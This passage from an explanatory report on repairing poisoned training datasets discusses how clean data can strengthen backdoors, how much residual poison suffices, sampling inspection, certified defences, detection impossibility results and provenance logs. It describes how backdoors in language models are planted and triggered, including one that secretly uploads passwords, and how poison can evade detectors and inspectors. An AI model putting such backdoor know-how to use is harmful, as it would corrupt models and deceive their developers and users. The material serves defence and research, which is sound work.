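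In the fixed-size version, every dataset had 30,000 lists and only the poisoned share changed. German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell to zero when all of them were. A second set of runs gave 36.7% at the same 30% share, so the height of the peak is uncertain, but the rate again rose and then fell.

More clean data also meant more training steps, which might have explained the fixed-poison result. Clarke and colleagues therefore trained a student on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took, and it still never answered in German. They didn't repeat this check for the smaller mixtures. But the effect also appeared in a small handwritten-digit classifier, where every run took the same number of steps. They fine-tuned it on 500 digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled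 digits from other classes. The classifier then mistook 9.8% of patched digits from those other classes for a 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised this rate to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean records help the model learn the trigger. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears with the task of continuing a list, so the model could associate German with either. It seems to associate German with the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. Clean lists that contain neither the name nor German rule out the task as the trigger, leaving the name.

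They express this in a simple statistical model. Let *b* be the number of poisoned records, *n* the number of clean ones, and *s* how closely the clean records resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The share of the trait that the student shows after the trigger is:

L = 1 / (1 + *c*/*b* + *c*/(*a* + *sn*))

The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's initial resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the trigger. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, L is 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated records leaves it at 3%. The 76% is close to the measured 72%, but this isn't strong evidence for the formula, because Clarke and colleagues chose the constants by hand.

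### Which clean records have this effect

Clarke and colleagues used bird names to compare several kinds of clean data. In the poisoned records, a user named Michael asked for a bird and the answer was an obsolete name from an 1838 book. Models trained on these records sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. The table shows how often they did so when the user was Michael. For the first three rows, 200 of the 5,000 training records were poisoned. The last row covers separate tests with datasets of various sizes.

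| Answers in the clean records | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4b |
|---|---|---|
| Modern names for the same birds | 60.1% | 74.3% |
| Names from the same book that are still in use | 39.8% | 32.0% |
| Other modern bird names | 41.0% | 45.7% |
| Answers to general instructions | at most 0.5% | at most 0.5% |

The clean records that most resembled the poisoned ones had the strongest effect. In the German experiment, general instructions likewise had no effect when they replaced all the clean lists. When they replaced half of the lists, they weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

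Large amounts of clean data sometimes suppressed the effect. With 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, German answers peaked at 10% and 24% in two runs, but with 200,000 clean ones they peaked at 0% and 2%. At that ratio, most batches (the records a model processes in one training step) contained no poisoned list. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the peak stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean ones.

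Clean data can also weaken poison when there is no trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study of subliminal learning in which the trait almost stopped spreading when a quarter of the data came from a teacher without it. Without a trigger, the clean records contradict the poisoned ones, and the model has nothing else to associate with the trait.

### What this could mean for repair

Clarke and colleagues did not test repair, so its effects have to be inferred. Their results are still worrying, because a good repair produces clean records that closely resemble the poisoned ones. A developer would want to replace an outdated bird name with the modern name for the same bird, and clean data of that kind strengthened the trait most.

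The fixed-size experiment approximates partial repair. If all 30,000 lists were poisoned and a developer replaced 70% of them with clean lists, the rate of German answers to Michael would rise from zero to about 59%. Deleting the same 70% would probably be safer, because the rate would likely stay at zero if the 9,000 remaining poisoned lists had no clean ones to be compared with.

This problem is unlikely in the running example, which already has 9,900 clean pairs. If those pairs closely resemble the poisoned ones, the formula with the same constants gives L = 6.2% with 100 poisoned pairs and 1.1% with 16. Removing poisoned pairs matters much more here than adding a few clean ones. The risk is greatest when nearly every record of one kind is poisoned, for example because one contractor wrote all the records for a task. A developer who can't repair nearly all of those records should probably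 delete them.

The effect could also depend on whether the replacement keeps the trigger. The clean records in these experiments never contained it. A replacement that kept the name Michael but came from a teacher without the German instruction should weaken the backdoor, as in Bouger and colleagues' unlearning method. Removing the trigger from every record should also work. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the lists, German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tested. Removing the trigger from only some of the poisoned records would leave the contrast in place.

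Partial repair could also hide a problem that an ordinary test would have found. Pallakonda and colleagues found that models often misbehaved even without the trigger when poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones. When there were at least as many clean conversations, most of the models that learned the backdoor misbehaved almost only with the trigger. A repair that removed just enough poison for the poisoned conversations to no longer outnumber the clean ones would make the model look safer while leaving the backdoor intact.

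### Why no percentage is safe

These findings are compatible because they concern different behaviours and different kinds of clean data.

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned records needed | Effect of more clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger, in pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | Between 100 and 250 | Little |
| Switching to German, in fine-tuning (Souly and colleagues) | 50 to 90 | Little |
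| Answering "Sure" (*The 'Sure' Trap*) | About 50 | Little |
| Secretly uploading passwords (Pallakonda and colleagues) | At least 750 | Ties the behaviour to its trigger |
| German learned from lists of numbers (Clarke and colleagues) | About 500, with 100,000 clean lists | Similar lists strengthen it, unless poison becomes too rare in each batch |

The number of poisoned records is the best general guide, since every attack in the table needed some minimum. But that minimum varies at least fifteenfold, and the proportion of poisoned records can still determine whether the behaviour appears only with the trigger. The kind of clean data can determine whether a model learns the behaviour at all. Model size also matters, since Hu and colleagues found that larger models learned the same backdoor more reliably from the same data.

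A percentage of residual poison therefore means little without the size of the dataset. In the running example, 0.16% is 16 pairs, fewer than any attack in the table needed. In a dataset of one million records, it would be 1,600, more than any of them needed. Much lower percentages can also be too high, since the largest model Hu and colleagues trained still sometimes ran the attacker's command when only 0.0005% of its pretraining data was poisoned.

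Even the figure of 16 depends on knowing that the attacker planted 100 pairs. A real developer knows only how many records the detector flagged, and would have to estimate how many poisoned ones it missed, for example by auditing a random sample.

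## What can show that a repaired dataset is clean

A developer who wants evidence that a repair has worked can have people inspect some of the records, test a model trained on the repaired data, use a training method that a few poisoned records can't sway, or document where every record came from. Each provides evidence for a different claim, and only some of those claims are about the dataset itself.

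### Inspecting a random sample

If a share *p* of the records is poisoned, the chance that *n* random records contain no poison is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a simple rule:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If inspectors find no poison in *n* random records, the developer can be 95% confident that the poisoned share is below about 3/*n*. For a sample of 300, the limit is 1%, or 100 of the 10,000 pairs in the running example. The dataset had that many poisoned pairs before repair, so finding no poison in the sample only just rules out a repair that achieved nothing. If 16 poisoned pairs remain, as in the last section, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The developer would have to inspect about 1,700 pairs to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

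Inspectors need a larger sample to check a larger dataset. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor at every model size. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of those 250, they have to read about 1.2% of the dataset, which is 12,000 records out of a million or 12 million out of a billion.

Inspectors can find more poison by reading the pairs most likely to contain it. In the last section's example, the detector flagged 294 pairs, and their replacements contain about 12 of the 16 remaining poisoned pairs. Reading all 294 replacements takes no more work than reading a random sample of 300 and could expose most of the surviving poison. The other four poisoned pairs are among the 9,706 that the detector passed. Inspectors would have to read about 5,100 of those for a 95% chance of finding even one, but every attack in the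 last section needed more than four poisoned pairs.

### What inspectors miss

These figures depend on inspectors recognising poison when they see it. Zeng and colleagues tested this in the experiment with 48 annotators described in the first section. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of each with a different attack. Three annotators from data-labelling companies inspected each dataset and marked every image, shown with its label, as clean or poisoned.

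| What the attacker changed | Attacks | Annotators | Poison missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| Image and label | 10 | 30 | 11% |
| Image only | 5 | 15 | Over 86% |

The 86% figure therefore comes from 15 annotators, not 48. It is still a bad result, since flagging a tenth of the images at random would have missed 90%. The annotators also flagged 9% of the clean images. Zeng and colleagues used only CIFAR-10, whose images are very small, and leave open whether people would do better with sharper images.

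If inspectors recognise only a share *d* of the poison, the limit rises to about 3/(*dn*). With *d* = 14%, finding no poison in a sample of 300 is consistent with a dataset that is about 7% poisoned, or more than 700 of the 10,000 pairs. Inspectors with the annotators' false-alarm rate would also flag about 27 clean records in that sample, and someone would have to check each one.

A developer can estimate *d* by adding known poisoned records to the sample and counting how many the inspectors catch. This only measures how well they recognise the kinds of poison the developer thought to include. In the running example, an inspector might mistake the attacker's odd phrase for a typing error the first time and become suspicious the second time, but only about 8% of random samples of 300 would contain two or more of the 16 poisoned pairs.

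### Testing the trained model

A developer can also train a model on the repaired data and test its behavior. This works well for a trigger the developer has already found, perhaps by comparing the flagged records. The developer adds the trigger to test prompts and measures the attack success rate. A low rate is good evidence that the model didn't learn that trigger in that training run, but it can't rule out other triggers.

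Some tests look for unknown triggers by trying small additions to the input that change the model's answers. Finding one doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports patches that worked like planted triggers in image models trained normally on clean data. A developer who runs such a search therefore needs a comparison, such as a model trained only on the reference pool, to know how many apparent triggers to expect without an attack. Researchers often omit this comparison. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) observes that almost all papers on defences report results only for models with backdoors, so the defences' false alarm rates are unknown.

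*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's inputs and outputs will reveal. The trainer can do this while following the agreed training procedure, by choosing numbers that are supposed to be random. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can inspect the model's weights.

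Both attacks require control of the training itself, which is much more than planting some records. A developer who trains a model from scratch needn't worry about them. But they could be present in a starting model or a rewriter that someone else trained, and a clean test result for either model is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Limiting the damage that poison can do

Certified defences don't need to find the poison. They come with a proof that an attacker who stays within stated limits can't do more than a certain amount of damage. The limits and the definition of damage vary a lot between defences.

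An early version by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, covers a developer who deletes outliers and then trains a simple classifier. The attacker can add a fixed number of records to *n* clean ones but can't alter the clean ones. The method finds the additions that do the most harm and uses them to calculate an approximate limit on the classifier's average test loss:

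limit = max over poison, min over models, of (total loss on clean and poisoned records) / *n*

The total loss is at least as large as the loss on the clean records, because the loss on the poisoned records is never negative. Relating this to the test loss also requires assuming that the dataset is large enough for the classifier to do about as well on new clean records as on the clean records it trained on, and that deleting outliers doesn't change the clean data much. The second assumption is doubtful for a dataset whose value lies partly in its rare records.

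How much protection this gives depends on the dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues first tested a filter that knew the true centre of each class. With 30% poison added, they could certify that the error in telling handwritten 1s from 7s would be at most 7%. On film reviews, an attack with only 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. A real filter would have to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, and when they tested one that did, the error on the digits reached 40% with 30% poison.

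This certificate is of little use for judging a repair. The calculation starts from a clean dataset, but the developer is still trying to establish that the repaired dataset is clean. The certificate also bounds only the average loss, which a backdoor hardly affects.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee for each prediction instead. The method divides the training data into groups, trains a separate classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote. A hash of each record determines its group, so adding or removing one record affects only one group and can change only one vote.

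Suppose a company uses this method to sort customer messages, with 10,000 training records in 50 groups of about 200. For a new message, 33 classifiers vote "access", 12 vote "billing" and five vote for something else. Each poisoned record can at most move one vote from "access" to "billing", which narrows the gap by two:

records tolerated = ⌊(33 − 12)/2⌋ = 10

After ten such changes, "access" still wins by 23 to 22, but an eleventh would reverse the result. (If ties go to the runner-up, one has to subtract 1 from the gap before halving it.) Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because it removes a record from one group and may add one to another. The prediction is therefore safe against ten added records but only five altered ones. Tolerating 16 added records would require a gap of at least 32 votes.

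Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images of handwritten digits against more than 500 added or removed images. On CIFAR-10, they could certify half against only nine, while the attacks that Han and colleagues ran on that dataset used 500. Smaller groups would tolerate more poison, but each classifier would learn from fewer examples. The method works particularly badly for rare subjects. If the 40 pairs about an uncommon metabolic disorder were spread over 50 groups, at least ten classifiers would never see one, and the rest would mostly see one or two. What they learned would rarely win a vote, just as a few poisoned records rarely do.

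The guarantee also covers inputs with a trigger, but it only means that the answer will be the one the classifiers would have given without the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that such a guarantee stops a backdoor only if the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison.

### Certificates for neighbours and for text

A nearest-neighbour vote comes with a similar guarantee and needs no groups. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, prove that each poisoned record can change at most one of the votes, even if the attacker altered an existing record. If *a* is the number of votes for the winning label and *b* the number for the runner-up, then, leaving ties aside:

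records tolerated = ⌈(*a* − *b*)/2⌉ − 1

This applies to relabelling. In the earlier example, a message about a changed phone had five neighbours, and "billing" won by three votes to two. The formula gives a tolerance of zero, so one poisoned neighbour could have decided the label. Even a unanimous vote of five tolerates only two poisoned records, and tolerating 16 requires a lead of 33 votes. The small values of *k* that suit retrieval therefore provide almost no protection of this kind.

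In tests on digits with 1,000 poisoned records, a version that counts all neighbours within a fixed distance had a certified accuracy 41% higher than partition and vote. Results on CIFAR-10 improved a lot when Jia and colleagues computed distances with CLIP. But the proof assumes that poisoning doesn't change the distances, so the guarantee no longer holds if the attacker also poisoned the embedding model's training data.

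*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends partition and vote to models that write text, by having the models vote on each token (a word or part of a word). The paper distinguishes two guarantees. "Stability" means that the attacker can't change the text at all, and "validity" means that the attacker can't cause a particular harmful output. Validity is often what matters, because a reply that opens differently may be just as safe, unless it says something harmful such as recommending mixing bleach with ammonia.

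Suppose ten models vote on the next word, with six votes for "water", three for "soap" and one for "ammonia". One poisoned record can't change the result, but two could switch two votes from "water" to "soap", which would then win by five to four. Making "ammonia" win takes three poisoned records, which would give it four votes and leave the other two words with three each. An attacker with two poisoned records therefore can't make the models choose "ammonia", although the attacker could still change the word to "soap".

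Certifying a whole sentence is harder because later words depend on earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker certify an agent's choice of tools against changes to up to 0.5% of the dataset, but in tests of models trained on human preferences, the stability guarantee covered only eight tokens. In ordinary backdoor tests, without the worst-case assumptions, the method cut the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Its main drawback is that every model has to run each time the system generates text.

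*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) lets a developer jointly limit how many training records the attacker changes, how far each input and label moves, and how much the test input changes. The method trains on random subsets with random noise added and calculates which combinations of limits leave the prediction the same. It can take into account that an attacker who alters pixels only slightly has less power than one who can replace whole images. The method assumes the attacker can't add or delete records, though, so the developer has to choose limits that match the real threat.

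None of these certificates is evidence that the data is clean. Ghitu and Wicker point out that their method doesn't assume clean data. A dataset with 16 poisoned pairs can produce the same certified predictions as one with none. A certificate also applies only to the voting or noise-trained system it was calculated for, so a developer who trains one ordinary model on the same data gets no protection from it.

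The certificate also requires a limit on the number of poisoned records, which must come from separate evidence. If the developer's only evidence is a clean sample of 300 pairs, the limit is about 100 of the 10,000 pairs. Tolerating 100 added records requires a lead of 200 votes, so the developer would need at least 200 models, each trained on about 50 pairs. Models trained on so little data would probably perform too poorly to use.

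### Predictions that hold under every possible repair

A developer may have several plausible replacements for a suspect record and no good way to choose between them. *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (Karlaš, Li and colleagues, 2020) examines when the choice makes no difference to a prediction. It gives each uncertain record a set of candidate versions. Picking one candidate for every record produces a "possible world", one way the repaired dataset could turn out. A prediction is certain if the classifiers trained on all possible worlds agree on it.

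With three candidates for each of 189 flagged records, there are 3¹⁸⁹ possible datasets, a number with 91 digits, which is far too many to check separately. For some classifiers, though, it is enough to check the extreme cases. Suppose a classifier gives each message the label of its single nearest neighbour. For one new message, the closest record with a fixed text has the label "access" and a similarity of 0.85. A suspect record has the label "billing", and its three candidate texts have similarities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Even the closest candidate is less similar to the message than the "access" record is, so the prediction is certain to be "access" whichever candidate is used. If one candidate had a similarity of 0.90, the prediction would depend on which candidate the repair used.

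*Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data* (Bian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a classifier that scores each label by counting how often a record's features occur with it. A prediction is certain if the predicted label's lowest possible score, across all ways to fill in the missing values, is higher than every other label's highest possible score. Checking this takes about as long as ordinary training and prediction.

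This could save work in a repair. If a developer has trusted test records and the predictions for all of them are certain, repairing the suspects more carefully probably won't change the model's ordinary accuracy. Karlaš and colleagues use the uncertain predictions to decide which records a person should clean next.

The guarantee assumes that one of the candidates is the true version of each record and that all the labels are correct. These are sensible assumptions when a customer's age is missing, but an attacker can break both. If all three candidates for a suspect come from the same poisoned website, the classifiers may agree only because every possible world contains that poison. The poisoned pairs that the detector missed are also in every world, because they have no alternative versions. And trusted test records without the trigger won't reveal a backdoor, even if every prediction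 for them is certain. (Bian and colleagues also study "poisoning", but they mean an attacker who deletes values from a table, so those results don't cover planted records.)

### Why the data alone can't settle the question

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that examining a dataset cannot always show whether it was poisoned, however good the detector. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and kept the label "cat". The trained model then leaned towards "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else, so the hat had become a backdoor trigger. But people do photograph cats in hats, and if ordinary cat owners had supplied the same pictures, nobody would have called the dataset poisoned. No examination of the records could tell the two cases apart, because the datasets would be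 identical.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't have to poison the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on ordinary ImageNet data label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers has a similar effect for the label "deer" on CIFAR-10.

Every detector must therefore assume something about the attack or about the clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four common assumptions, and the table shows how each can fail.

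| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned records have different embeddings from clean ones | An attacker who knows the defence can design poison that blends in |
| The trigger is small or has a simple form | The trigger can be an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned records don't help the model with clean ones | Some clean-label poison does help |
| Patterns shared by many records are enough for good accuracy | Some useful patterns appear in only a few records |

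The last assumption is the one behind partition and vote, and it explains why certified accuracy is often low.

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let *g*(*k*) be a model's average output on records with a certain feature when *k* training records have that feature. The feature's strength is how much one more record would add:

strength = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

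To estimate this for a red square planted in 1% of CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, though their practical detector uses a faster approximation. They defend the assumption by arguing that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better backdoor, so there would be no reason for a defence to flag the weaker trigger first.

That argument about risk is reasonable, but acting on it could harm the repair, because a clean dataset also has a strongest feature. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, which is a strong feature because each extra picture of it quickly improves the model. A detector that removes the records with the strongest feature might first remove the rare records that a developer most wants to keep.

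Pichler and colleagues later made the argument more precise. They consider a detector that is given the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data, but no information about the attack. They prove that if the number of possible records is unlimited, for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than random guessing.

For example, suppose clean records are equally likely to be any of a million possible texts, and the attacker draws only from a hidden tenth of them. Every poisoned record could then also be a clean one. Because that tenth is hidden, a detector can only check whether records repeat more often than they would in clean data, and it needs hundreds of records before repeats become common. The size of the dataset it needs grows with the square root of the number of possible records. For CIFAR-10 images, that square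 root has thousands of digits.

The result concerns detectors that must work against every attack. A standard statistical test can work if the developer knows what the attacker's records look like, and detection is also possible if poisoned records could never occur in clean data. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors succeed in specific cases, but conclude that each successful detector relies on some knowledge of the attacker, even if its designers don't say so.

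Knowing what kind of function a model computes can sometimes help a defender. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a game in which an attacker changes what a function does on a trigger and almost nowhere else, and a defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. If a computer can efficiently learn the kind of function involved, it can also efficiently defend it. Defence is even easier than learning for small decision trees, but they show that efficient defence is impossible for general circuits of moderate size under a cryptographic assumption. These results are about finished functions rather than datasets, so they suggest where a defence might succeed but don't show that any particular repair has worked.

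### Copying a clean record instead of rewriting

A developer can be more certain about the narrower question of how much of the suspect text could have got into its replacement. If the developer copies a whole record from a reference pool that the attacker never reached, none of the suspect text can get through. It affects only which record the developer picks.

Replacing a suspect record with a copy of one of 5,000 records in a pool can pass on at most log₂(5,000), or about 12.3, bits of information from the suspect. A rewriter that takes the suspect as input and generates 256 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 128,000, could pass on up to about 4,300 bits. Most rewriters will pass on far less, but developers can't easily prove it. With copying, the size of the pool sets the limit, and even an attacker who fully controls which record is chosen can't insert a trigger that no record in the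 pool contains.

This argument covers only one of the ways poison can return. It holds only if the pool is clean and the developer replaces every part of the suspect record, including its label, caption and any attached notes.

Selection can also skew the dataset without planting any text. An attacker who knows what is in the pool and which embedding the developer uses could write 96 poisoned pairs whose closest matches all recommend one brand of accounting software. Every copy would be clean, and each recommendation might be fair by itself, but the dataset would go from, say, 20 of these recommendations to 116. This could also happen by accident, because a few general records may be the closest match for many different suspects.

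Limiting how often the developer can copy each record prevents the worst of this. A stricter approach uses the suspect record only to choose one of, say, 20 broad topics, then draws a clean record on that topic at random. The suspect then conveys at most log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits, but the replacement matches it less closely. If the developer ignores the suspect, it conveys nothing, and the repair amounts to deleting it and adding a random clean record.

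Even with close matches, copying amounts to deleting the suspect record and adding a similar one. It is the safer choice when the developer wants to keep the balance of subjects in the dataset, but it can't preserve a fact that appears only in the suspect record.

### Provenance, hashes and repair logs

The argument about copying holds only if the attacker never reached the pool. Nobody can check that by reading the records, so the evidence has to come from their provenance. Provenance is also a practical answer to the impossibility results, because it gives the developer information about the attacker that the dataset doesn't contain. For example, if one contractor wrote all the suspect pairs and had no access to the pool, the developer doesn't have to guess what the trigger looks like.

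The NSA's guidance recommends digital signatures, which show that the holder of a particular key approved a file. Hashes show whether the file has changed since. Neither shows that the original content was clean.

Repair creates a new problem for provenance, because the replacement no longer matches the hash of the original and may draw on several sources. The developer therefore needs a log that records, for each repaired record:

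- the hash and source of the original, and the reason for flagging it
- the identity, source and hash of every clean example retrieved
- the rewriter's version, instructions and settings, if there was a rewriter
- the hash of the replacement, and the name of anyone who reviewed it

If the developer later learns that a record in the pool was poisoned, it can use the log to find the replacements that used that record and redo only those. Without the log, it would have to repeat the whole repair or guess which replacements were affected. The developer should also keep the originals where the training software can't reach them, so that it can reverse a bad repair. Signing the log and storing it separately from the dataset makes it harder for someone who tampers with the data to hide the change.

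A complete log shows that the developer carried out the repair as described, but not that the method was good. A developer could follow and document every step correctly while retrieving examples from a poisoned pool.

### Conditions for trusting a repair

These kinds of evidence cover different failures, so a good result on one can't make up for a missing result on another. A developer can reasonably trust a repaired dataset for a particular use if the conditions below hold.

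| Condition | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The reference pool comes from sources that the attacker probably couldn't reach | Poison returns through the matches |
| The rewriter learned from separate data and belongs to a different family from the model being trained | The rewriter adds a backdoor or passes on a hidden trait |
| Replacements take as little as possible from the suspect text | A trigger or planted instruction survives the rewrite |
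| The developer limits how often it uses each clean record | Clean copies skew the dataset |
| Inspectors read every replacement and a random sample of the other records, and catch most of the known poison mixed in | Failed replacements and missed poison go unnoticed |
| The upper limit on remaining poison, after allowing for what inspectors miss, is below what a plausible attack needs | A low percentage hides enough records for a backdoor |
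| A model trained on the repaired data passes tests for known triggers, compared with a model trained on trusted data | A known backdoor survives, or a natural quirk looks like one |
| Signed logs and hashes cover the originals, the pool and the replacements | Someone changes the data after the repair, or the developer can't trace a mistake |

The first condition deserves the most effort because several of the others depend on it. An impure pool can corrupt the rewriter's output, spoil the comparison model and invalidate the argument for copying. The condition about remaining poison is the hardest to meet. In the running example, even inspectors with perfect judgement would have to check about 600 random pairs and find no poison to bring the limit on remaining poison down to 50 pairs, and 50 pairs were enough for some of the attacks in the last section.
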